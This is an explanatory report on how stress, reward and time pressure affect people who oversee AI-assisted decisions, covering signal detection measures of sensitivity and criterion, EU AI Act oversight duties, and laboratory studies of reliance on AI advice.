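# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions and the detection of errors caused by stress and reward

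## What is an affect-driven error in an AI-assisted decision?

An affect-driven error is one that arises when stress, time pressure, money or praise changes a person's judgement, sometimes without the person realising it. In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person monitors an AI system's output and steps in when it is wrong. Hospitals, banks and public agencies rely on this oversight for important decisions about people's lives, but it only works if the person notices both the system's mistakes and their own.

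In an invented example, a reviewer at a benefits office approves or rejects an AI system's recommendations to pay or refuse claims. The office pays her for each case she closes, and by Thursday afternoon she is thirty cases behind. The system then recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much. It has mistakenly counted a one-off back payment as monthly income, and the bank statement that proves this is in the file, two clicks away. She reads the summary, finds it plausible and approves the refusal.

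She has plainly made an error. Whether pressure caused it is a harder question, and it needs some vocabulary.

Affect covers feelings and bodily arousal, including emotion, mood, stress and the response to reward. Stress is the state of strain that arises when demands exceed what a person feels able to meet. A reward is any gain, such as money or praise, that results from a person's actions. Incidental affect has a cause unrelated to the decision, such as a reviewer's quarrel at home. Integral affect comes from the decision itself, such as pity for the claimant or unease at an inconsistent file. It need not mislead, since the unease may be the first sign of a real mistake. Office pressures are harder to classify. The backlog is unrelated to this claimant, but the reviewer's fee depends on closing this case, whether or not the decision is correct.

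An affect-driven error is a wrong decision that the same person, with the same information, would probably not have made without the stress, reward or emotion. This report covers such errors in AI-assisted decisions, which a person makes after seeing an AI system's recommendation, or by approving or rejecting it. The person making the decision is also the overseer, who is responsible for noticing and correcting errors in the system's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for designing oversight, treats the overseer as a role, so one radiologist can both use a diagnostic system and oversee it.

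Automation bias, which is easily confused with these terms, is giving an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence warrants. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence, as the reviewer did. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when nobody looks for an expired document because the software did not flag one. Neither form requires stress, and a rested reviewer with an empty queue can show both. Some affect-driven errors also don't involve automation bias. For example, a reviewer who rejects a sound recommendation out of irritation with the software gives it too little weight.

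### Three things she might have noticed

The reviewer could have noticed that the recommendation was wrong by checking it against the bank statement. She could have noticed that her own decision was wrong when she remembered, perhaps a minute later, that she hadn't opened the statement. Or she could have noticed that the backlog was making her more inclined to approve.

Finding an AI's error, noticing one's own stress, finding one's own mistake and explaining that mistake are separate tasks. If a reviewer rejects a correct recommendation because she is irritable, the error is hers, not the AI's. She may know she is rattled without knowing which of the day's forty approvals were mistaken. If she catches a mistake on a second reading, she can correct it for the claimant without learning why she made it.

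The cause is the hardest to establish, for her and for anyone studying her. The definition compares what she did with what she would have done if she had been calmer, which nobody can observe. Calm reviewers miss errors too. Suppose she misses 8 of 20 wrong recommendations when calm and 12 of 20 under pressure. Pressure then accounts for about 4 of the 12 misses, assuming it never helped her catch an error she would otherwise have missed, but we can't tell which 4. For any single miss, the odds are two to one that it would have happened anyway.

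To establish affect-driven errors, researchers randomly assign people to handle similar cases with or without pressure and attribute the difference in error rates to the pressure. This shows how pressure affects the error rate, but not whether it caused a particular error. The comparison also needs many cases, because a fall from catching 12 of 20 wrong recommendations to catching 8 of 20 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 60% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly a hundred wrong recommendations in each condition. If the AI errs one time in ten, that means about a thousand reviewed cases per condition, far more than a manager would have from one week's figures for one reviewer.

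Even a good comparison may not show how the pressure affected the decision. A reviewer on piece rates might read less carefully without realising it, or she might calmly decide that opening the statement is not worth the fee she would lose. Both decisions meet the definition, because the reward made the difference in each. But in the second case she has nothing to discover about herself, because she already knows why she left the statement unopened.

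### Catching errors and being ready to object

Each reviewed recommendation ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Hit (a caught error) | Miss |
| AI is right | False alarm (a false override) | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, or catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that an overseer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Both rates are needed to judge an overseer, because one who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

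Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a better way to study the problem. The theory describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, and here the signal is an AI error. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Whether a reviewer has correctly detected an unfair output depends on the standard of fairness, so somebody must choose that standard first.

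The idea is that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some impression, weak or strong, that something is off. Wrong recommendations leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Picture two bell curves along one line, the curve for correct outputs on the left and the curve for wrong outputs on the right. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their peaks. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the unit is the standard deviation, and a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell signal from noise at all. The criterion, c, is the point on the line beyond which the reviewer objects. It captures how much evidence of error she needs. Both follow from the two rates:

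d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.253 and 5% gives −1.645. When hits are defined as caught AI errors, someone who readily accepts the AI's output has a high c, and someone who readily objects has a low c. The formulas assume the two curves are equally wide, which may be only approximately true of real judgements.

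In a made-up example, the benefits reviewer checks 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. When calm, she catches 12 of the 20 errors and falsely overrides 9 of the 180 correct outputs. Her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, so d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.9. Under pressure, she catches only 8 errors. How to interpret that drop depends on how her false overrides change.

| | Calm | Under pressure, false overrides fall | Under pressure, false overrides stay the same |
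|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| False overrides, of 180 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.90 | 1.87 | 1.39 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Total errors | 17 | 15 | 21 |

If false overrides fall to 3, her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell bad recommendations from good ones, is almost unchanged, and she has only become more willing to accept recommendations. If false overrides stay at 9, her sensitivity has fallen. The catch rate is 40% either way, so an office that tracked only catches could not distinguish these two problems, which need different remedies. More training in spotting bad recommendations would do little for a reviewer who already spots them and lets them through. If a reviewer has become worse at spotting them, telling her to object more often would lead her to catch a few more errors but override many more correct outputs.

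The total number of mistakes can also mislead. In the middle column, she makes 15 mistakes under pressure and 17 when calm, so an office that tracked accuracy would see an improvement. But under pressure she lets through 4 more wrong recommendations (misses) and makes 6 fewer false overrides. The change does net harm if a miss is more than one and a half times as harmful as a false override, which is surely the case if a colleague rechecks every override and nobody rechecks approvals.

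Costs like these are what should determine the criterion in the first place. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets this out for people working with a classification system: the best criterion is the one that maximises expected payoff, given the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the standard model, the calm reviewer's criterion is the best choice for someone who regards a miss as about 2.4 times as costly as a false override. In the middle column she acts as though the two cost about the same. In the last column the implied ratio is still 2.4. (Her c rises there only because c counts from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint has moved as the curves drew together.)

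This is why payment per case is a plausible cause. It changes the consequences of errors for the reviewer but not for the claimant. Each objection takes time for which the reviewer isn't paid, and missing an error doesn't reduce her pay that week, so she earns more by setting a higher criterion for objecting. This is a prediction from the theory, not a finding about real reviewers.

Experimental evidence suggests that the criterion can shift without a clear change in performance. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided. Others saw recommendations from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, which were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with unaided participants, it was 0.19 lower for those who saw a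 plain recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, stayed close to the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but not a steadier criterion.

A "hit" in that experiment meant spotting a theme, not detecting an AI error, so the lower criterion means that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The participants were laypeople who did 20 puzzles each, so the results are weak evidence about professionals.

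Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, drew on a much larger set of AI-assisted decisions, with over 41,000 judgements in ten datasets that ranged from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. Their model distinguishes between people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and their general readiness to take advice. People fell short on both, and they were too reluctant to take advice, which counts against the view that overseers simply approve whatever the AI recommends. The teams' results support using the method in AI-assisted work, but neither team set out to test stress or pay, so how pressure affects either quantity remains open.

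Gaube and colleagues give a plausible account of where affect would act. In their framework, overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Lapses of attention and motivation can stop them noticing a cue, and the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions affect how they interpret the cues they do notice. If this is right, exhaustion would mostly lower d′ and piece rates would mostly move the criterion, though one pressure could do both. They also warn specifically about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

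### Confidence in one's own decisions

So far d′ has measured how well the reviewer detects the AI's errors. Detecting her own errors is a different skill, which psychologists usually study by measuring how confident people are in their decisions.

Suppose she records after every case how confident she is in her decision. When calm, she is right in 183 of 200 cases, or 91.5%. If her average confidence is 97%, she is overconfident by 5.5 percentage points. This is her confidence bias, the amount by which her average confidence is above or below her accuracy.

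Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her correct decisions from her wrong ones. If she was also 97% sure on the 17 cases she got wrong, her confidence doesn't help her choose which files to reopen. If it dropped to 70% on most of those 17, she could find many of her mistakes by rereading the cases she was least sure about.

The two can change independently. An anxious reviewer might lower her confidence ratings by ten points on every case. She would look humbler, and might even seem better calibrated, but she would be no better at finding her mistakes. A reviewer with excellent metacognitive sensitivity still learns only that a decision may be wrong, because her doubt could come from a confusing file as easily as from the backlog.

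### What European law expects of an overseer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes some of this a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page confirms that these include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The hypothetical reviewer would be an overseer under the Act.

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26, also on the Commission's site, requires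 the organisation that uses the system, in this case the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk AI in public authorities, so some benefits offices may have longer.

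Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since the reviewer could know all about the bias and still approve the wrong refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The example supports their argument, because the provider wrote the software but the office set the piece rate. Neither article of the Act mentions stress, time pressure or pay. The "necessary support" in Article 26 might include a manageable workload, but the wording does not settle this. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers for general readers, calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" because there is limited evidence that overseers reduce risk in the way intended.

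In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight of automated systems, with or without AI. Two of these are that automation leaves human judgement unaffected and that a decision stops being automated once a person signs it off. Organisations also wrongly assume that overseers have the authority to decide, can override the system in practice, know what to do, are in a fit mental state to do it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected.

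Two of its cases resemble the invented one. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but they worked under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, and many processed the notices without a proper check.

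Both cases show pressure and failed oversight occurring together outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of affect-driven error than they look. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides may see a mistake clearly and feel calm, yet still let it stand. The EDPS describes no comparison between Robodebt staff who had volume targets and similar staff who did not, so we cannot tell how many of the incorrect notices came from judgement impaired by pressure and how many from staff following instructions.

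## How do stress and reward change the way people use AI advice?

Researchers can distinguish impaired judgement from obedience in a controlled experiment, but not from the records of a failing office. Few such experiments include an AI adviser, so the evidence on the general effects of stress and reward comes from people who made decisions alone.

### What stress and reward do to thinking

The body responds to stress at two speeds, as Doroc, Yadav and Murawski explain in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025). In the fast fight-or-flight response, adrenaline raises heart rate and perspiration within seconds, and both settle within minutes. The slower response releases cortisol, a hormone that frees up stored energy. Cortisol rises within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressful event. In the paper's experiment, participants'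 bad mood wore off while their cortisol was still raised. An unpleasant meeting at ten o'clock could therefore still affect how the benefits reviewer handles a claim at a quarter to eleven, even if she feels fine by then.

Stress changes activity in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that supports complex and flexible thinking and directs attention. Doroc and colleagues describe a growing consensus that acute stress weakens planning and working memory, the ability to hold and combine information for a few seconds. A reviewer needs working memory to keep the AI's income figure in mind while she reads the bank statement. If stress weakens it, she should find it harder to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and her d′ should fall. Stress may also lead people to favour quick answers over considered ones. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions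 With Automation*, cite an experiment in which people who had taken hydrocortisone, a drug form of cortisol, did worse on a test that pits analysis against intuition.

Stress can also be helpful. Doroc and colleagues cite evidence that it helps people hold back impulses and learn from negative feedback, though McGuire and Bernkopf cite a study in which stress made people worse at using feedback.

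Reward works partly by motivating people to try harder. In brain-imaging studies that McGuire and Bernkopf cite, people who could earn money showed more activity in areas involved in controlling thought, and they responded faster without doing worse. But the prospect of a reward can be pleasant or unpleasant. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite research in which the threat of losing a bonus put people under more pressure than the chance of earning one, so an office that docks pay for mistakes is applying stress as well as reward.

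Doroc and colleagues put 42 people, mostly university students, through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of inducing stress in the laboratory. Participants had to argue for their dream job in front of two supposed experts, then count down from 2,047 in steps of 17. On another day they did a harmless version, talking about their hobbies and counting up in steps of 15. After each session they solved 72 puzzles, with up to 40 seconds for each. In each puzzle they saw eight items with weights and values, and had to say whether any combination was valuable enough without being too heavy. They got about 90% of the easy puzzles right and 69% of the hard ones.

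The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose. Their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in cortisol response. Almost all of the harm came on puzzles where people ran out of time, with a fall of 4.5 points compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 on the rest. Higher cortisol also made people who ran out of time less likely to answer "yes", so stress may have biased them towards one answer as well as making them less accurate. The researchers noticed the role of time only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

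Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, found much less. They gave 194 people either a group version of the same stress test or a calm alternative, then asked them to choose between safer and riskier coin-toss lotteries. Stress didn't change people's attitude to risk overall, and a further analysis gave substantial support for there being no effect. The results of the 16 earlier studies in their table vary widely, and include more risk-taking, less risk-taking and no change. Only two of the 16 considered that stress might make people choose more erratically. That matters because someone who sometimes picks the wrong lottery by mistake can look more cautious than she is.

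The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Doroc and colleagues measured whether people could find a right answer on puzzles that strained working memory, while Parslow and Rose measured what people preferred when the choice was simple. The type of stressor also matters. Parslow and Rose note that holding a hand in cold water raises heart rate but doesn't trigger a cortisol response without an audience. So "stress makes people take risks" and "stress makes people think badly" are both too general to apply to someone who reviews an AI's output. Checking a claim against a bank statement resembles the puzzles, since there is a right answer to find, while deciding not to open the statement is closer to a gamble.

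### How experiments measure reliance

The distinction between erratic choices and a real change in preference resembles the one between sensitivity and criterion in AI-assisted work.

In many experiments, people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and can then change their answer. If there are only two possible answers, one side must be right and the other wrong whenever the person and the AI disagree. Researchers can then measure how often people accept correct advice after answering wrongly, and how often they reject wrong advice after answering correctly.

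Suppose pressure only makes people more deferential. They will take more of the correct advice and resist less of the wrong advice, and their criterion for objecting has risen. If they take less of the correct advice and also resist less of the wrong advice, their sensitivity has fallen. In the notation from the first section, treating resistance to wrong advice as a hit:

d′ = z(correct advice taken) + z(wrong advice resisted)

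c = ½[z(correct advice taken) − z(wrong advice resisted)]

These figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. They exclude cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, when an error is most likely to go undetected.

### Stressed people with an AI adviser

McGuire and Bernkopf ran the most direct test of stress and reward together. They recruited 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, including 75 on active military duty and 63 men. Half went through the Trier test and half through its harmless version. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but only some knew about the money and saw it on the screen. Participants predicted the next number in a sequence of ones, twos and threes, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. Two AI partners alternated every ten rounds. The researchers described both as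 about 90% reliable, which was true of one, but the other was right 60% of the time.

The stress test raised both cortisol and anxiety. People followed the better partner more often, but neither stress nor money had a significant overall effect on how often they followed the AI when they disagreed with it.

The effects appeared when the researchers analyzed the men separately. Among men who didn't know about the money, stressed men followed the reliable AI less often than calm men. Stressed men who knew about the money followed the reliable AI 27 percentage points more often than the unreliable one, compared with only 10 points for stressed men who didn't know. Stress seems to have made the men less able to tell the reliable AI from the unreliable one, and knowing about the money seems to have reversed that effect.

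This result would be important if it held up, but it's fragile. It comes from the men alone, and there were too few women for a comparison. The key interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.043), and COVID closures had left the sample smaller than planned. McGuire and Bernkopf's conclusion that stress and motivation both affected reliance depends on these male-only figures.

They also treat reliance close to an AI's true reliability as a sign of good judgement, but it isn't necessarily one. Someone who is less accurate than a 90% reliable partner, and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, does best by following it every time. We also can't tell whether d′ or the criterion moved, because the published figures show how often people followed each partner without separating when it was right from when it was wrong.

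In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) used a milder kind of stress. Thirty-six people, in three groups of 12, read about a COVID emergency of low, medium or high severity and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. They then planned a schedule and chose supplies for quarantine, first alone and then with recommendations from a virtual adviser called NAO. The high-stress group rated their trust in NAO at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7 in the low-stress group. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted its advice.

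When people chose supplies for a group, highly stressed participants accepted 55% of the advice that differed from their first choice, and low-stress participants accepted 30%. The difference was not statistically significant, but each stress group had only 12 people, and an experiment would need about 30 in each to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In interviews, some participants gave a plausible reason for the difference. Six members of the high-stress group said they were more inclined to follow NAO when other people's welfare was involved. One said they felt unsure and assumed that choices based on algorithms must be better.

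Yang and colleagues also measured blood oxygen at 19 points over the prefrontal cortex. Among highly stressed people, activity rose significantly at nine points when they decided alone but at only four when they had advice. In the low-stress group, the number rose from three without advice to seven with it. Yang and colleagues link this to the stressed group's lower trust. It could equally mean that stressed people left more of the thinking to the adviser, and the number of active points can't show which explanation is right. Because the choices had no correct answers, there was no AI accuracy to report and there were no errors to catch, so neither d′ nor the criterion can be calculated.

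Stress raised people's stated trust in both AI partners in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment but lowered it in Yang and colleagues'. It did not significantly change how often people overall took the advice in either experiment. An office that monitored stress by asking staff how much they trust the software could easily misjudge how they use it.

### More money at stake

The effects of strain are uncertain, but people might be more careful if they had a stronger reason to be. Haduong and Smith tested this with 302 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are about 55% accurate at this, barely better than chance. The AI model was 86% accurate on the full test set, but the researchers chose reviews on which its advice was right exactly half the time, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

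Each participant worked under three sets of rules. In the ordinary condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In the payment-pressure condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the time-pressure condition, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, or a written explanation from ChatGPT.

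The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The threat's effect on how they used the advice depended on the explanation. With highlighted words, they took more of the correct advice and resisted wrong advice about as well as without the threat, which would mean slightly better sensitivity. With ChatGPT's explanations, they took less of the correct advice and resisted less of the wrong advice, which points to worse sensitivity. With no explanation, they took about as much correct advice but resisted less of the wrong advice. These changes were mostly small, and Haduong and Smith didn't correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons they made.

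The title of an earlier version of Haduong and Smith's paper said that performance pressure "improves" AI-assisted decision making. The current title says "influences" instead, which fits their report of no consistent benefit.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a clearer but worrying pattern. Participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again with an AI that was right on 28 of them (70%). Of the 52 people in the final analysis, 24 had low stakes, with a £1.50 bonus and a mild disease. The other 28 believed they could earn £4.50 and read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice.

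The high-stakes group did take longer over their decisions with the AI. But they were no more accurate, and they made significantly more mistakes on the cases that the AI got wrong. Johnson also measured the two rates that apply to disagreements. His medians give a rough idea of what changed:

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice taken | 61% | 67% |
| Wrong advice resisted | 42% | 33% |
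| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the medians | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from the medians | 0.24 | 0.44 |

On these figures, people in both groups could hardly tell right advice from wrong when they disagreed with it, and the higher stakes mainly made them more willing to accept it. This reading is tentative, because medians are a crude basis for the calculation and neither rate differed significantly between the groups. The fall in resistance to wrong advice was close to significant (p = 0.054), but the rise in correct advice taken could easily be chance (p = 0.51).

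The bonus makes the deference more surprising. To keep any of the £4.50, participants needed an accuracy above 75%, but someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%. They had also seen the AI fail 6 times in 20 during the tutorial. Even so, the participants with more at stake followed its wrong recommendations more often.

Johnson adds that people with high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates support a weaker conclusion. With low stakes, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that people would stick to a correct answer against wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). High stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to almost exactly 1, so extra time seems to have become unhelpful rather than harmful. Even this is uncertain, because people chose how long to spend and probably spent longer on the pictures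 that confused them.

It's also unclear how much higher the stakes felt to the high-stakes group. Both groups gave the diagnoses the same median importance rating, 5 out of 5. Perhaps the low-stakes participants already took the task seriously, or the larger bonus affected behaviour without making the task feel more important.

### Less time to decide

Time pressure has the most consistent effect on AI-assisted decisions. It is an unusual kind of stress because a deadline can make people anxious and also leaves them less time to check the AI's advice.

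In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of rules. Some had no AI help, some saw a recommendation and an explanation before they decided, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. Another group got a mixture. To create time pressure, the researchers showed two timers, one for the time remaining overall and one meant to hurry people through the current puzzle.

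In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without this pressure. Under pressure, people followed wrong advice more often when advice came before their own decision than when they got help in other ways, and they were also faster. Without pressure, neither difference appeared.

Anchoring is a likely explanation. People often start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it. When time is short, they stop adjusting sooner, so their final answer stays close to the recommendation. This suggests an organisation could reduce the harm by changing when the advice appears.

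The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without the timer. People changed their behaviour when they first faced time pressure, then mostly kept the new behaviour after the timer disappeared. If this also happens in offices, a reviewer who has learned to rush through a backlog may keep rushing after clearing it. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who followed a lot of wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. Some people seem much more prone to this than others, a difference that an average can hide.

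Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and how often people followed wrong advice. People could follow wrong advice more often because of a higher criterion or lower sensitivity. Anchoring could plausibly cause either, since a hurried person may check less and also need a stronger reason to depart from the recommendation.

Haduong and Smith's results on time pressure are clearer evidence of which of the two changed, and they match the pattern of falling sensitivity. Among participants who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the deadline significantly reduced both the amount of correct advice they took and the amount of wrong advice they resisted. Participants also rushed more than they needed to. They had 30 seconds to earn their bonus but used only about 20, compared with 30 when there was no limit.

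This doesn't fit Haduong and Smith's explanation that hurried people "relied heavily" on the AI. One participant described going along with its decisions in the timed cases, and two said in the survey that they had relied on it significantly or entirely. If most people had done that, they would have taken more of the correct advice, but they took less. Their decisions seem to have become more erratic, with some people accepting the AI's advice too easily and others sticking to a hasty first answer.

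The effect of time pressure also depends on when people are rushed. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and others in which people gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice. Time pressure sometimes increased reliance on the advice and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on which step the researchers hurried. Plausibly, people who have little time to form their own view have less basis for challenging the advice. If they have time to form a view but not to read the advice, it is easiest to keep their first answer.

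McGuire and Bernkopf mention an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which time pressure increased people's overall reliance on automation. Together with the other results, this suggests that hurried people often rely on recommendations, though they can also ignore them.

All of these participants spent about half an hour role-playing a job that was not their own. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 ambulance and other emergency clinicians across the United States, who work under real pressure. The clinicians described tunnel vision in emergencies and "falling to the level of training", meaning that they fall back on what they have practised.

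Hou and colleagues relate this to an earlier simulation in which stressed paramedics still completed their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. Similarly, a stressed overseer might correctly follow the routine for approving a recommendation but miss the one odd detail that should have stopped her.

The interviews record what clinicians said about stress, but they don't measure how people use AI advice. AI is still uncommon in this work, and the clinicians talked about it largely as a future tool. They worried about its reliability, its sensitivity to context and the extra friction it might add to their work. We can't infer from these worries whether the same people would question a wrong recommendation with a patient in front of them. Nobody compared their decisions with and without stress, so both d′ and the criterion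 are unknown.

### Why the results conflict

Higher stakes can make people work harder, defer more to the AI, or both. Participants in Haduong and Smith's payment condition and in Johnson's high-stakes group spent longer on their decisions, so the extra money did affect how they worked. It didn't make them more accurate because there was little more for them to find. Someone who studies a hotel review for another ten seconds is unlikely to discover whether it is fake. She may only become less sure of her first impression, and then accepting the AI's verdict is the easiest way to decide. Johnson similarly suggests that uncertain people under pressure may pass responsibility to the AI.

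Many real overseers have better evidence than the participants in these experiments did. The benefits reviewer, for example, can open the bank statement and see that the AI is wrong, so trying harder could help the reviewer catch the error. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of motivation when good evidence is available. They also suggest that telling people a decision is important will do little if they have no independent way to check it.

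The results are also hard to compare because the researchers used AIs of different accuracy. McGuire and Bernkopf saw it as a benefit when stressed men with a known reward followed the 90% reliable partner more often. Johnson counted it as a failure when people with more to lose accepted more wrong advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A single tendency to defer could have produced both results. Deferring raises performance when the AI is much better than the person, but lowers it when the person would have caught the AI's errors. Several of these studies don't report the separate rates at which people followed right and wrong advice, which are needed to tell whether one tendency explains both results.

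The pressures also differ. The Trier test raises cortisol but then lets people concentrate, while a deadline keeps interrupting them. In Doroc and colleagues' puzzles, most of the harm from stress occurred when people also ran out of time. None of the experiments with an AI adviser crossed a stress test with a deadline, even though a backlog imposes both stress and time pressure. None made people angry or praised them either, so this evidence can't be generalized to every kind of affect.

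In the experiments by McGuire and Bernkopf, Haduong and Smith, and Johnson, pay depended on being right. Haduong and Smith's payment condition raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30, whether the mistake was accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Because the relative cost of the two mistakes stayed the same, so did the best criterion for accepting advice. Participants had more reason to be careful but no financial reason to become more or less willing to object.

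The benefits reviewer's piece rate, by contrast, gives her a reason to object less. None of these three experiments paid people for volume regardless of accuracy, so we can't infer from them how much less she would object.

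## Can people tell when stress or reward is distorting their judgement?

A reviewer who knew that her backlog or piece rate was swaying her judgement could slow down, reopen some files or ask a colleague to check them. But she might feel tense, or suspect that a decision is wrong, without realising that the tension caused the mistake.

Researchers use questionnaires to measure what people feel, and confidence ratings to measure how well they recognise their own errors. They study the link between a feeling and an error by asking people what influenced them, or by telling people where a feeling came from and seeing whether their judgement changes. All the evidence in this section comes from tasks without AI advice, in which people compared visual patterns, memorised words, placed bets or rated their own lives.

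### Separating self-knowledge from skill

People's confidence tells you more about whether they are right when they are good at the task. If a reviewer finds most files clear and a few baffling, most of her mistakes will be in the baffling ones, and she will probably have felt unsure about them. If she struggles with every file, she'll feel unsure about all of them, and her doubts won't show which ones she got wrong. So if stress made people worse at a task, their confidence would become less informative even if they monitored themselves as well as before.

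To rule out differences in skill, experimenters adjust the task's difficulty until everyone is about equally accurate. In a common method called a staircase, the computer makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after one wrong answer. These adjustments balance when the chance of getting two in a row right is 50%, so accuracy settles near the square root of 0.5, or 71%. If two groups are equally accurate but one group's confidence is a poorer guide to its mistakes, a difference in skill is unlikely to be the reason.

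Researchers can also correct for skill when they analyse the data. They use a person's confidence ratings to estimate meta-d′, the sensitivity (d′) that would produce equally informative ratings if the person's confidence used all the evidence behind their decisions. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency. Someone with a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an efficiency of 0.7, so some of the evidence that guided their choices didn't inform their confidence.

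### Stress can blunt self-knowledge without lowering performance

Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, put 120 Chilean students through the Trier Social Stress Test and measured their cortisol. A year later they invited 27 of them back, nine each with a high, medium or low cortisol response. In each of 320 trials, participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, picked the one with a higher-contrast patch, and rated their confidence. To cause mild stress, the experimenter came in halfway through and said there was a problem with their responses.

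The three groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, which averaged 83%, or in confidence, which averaged 84%. But they did differ in metacognitive sensitivity, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ratings are no better than chance at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. The low-cortisol group scored 0.78, the medium group 0.73 and the high group 0.68, though only the difference between the high and low groups was statistically significant.

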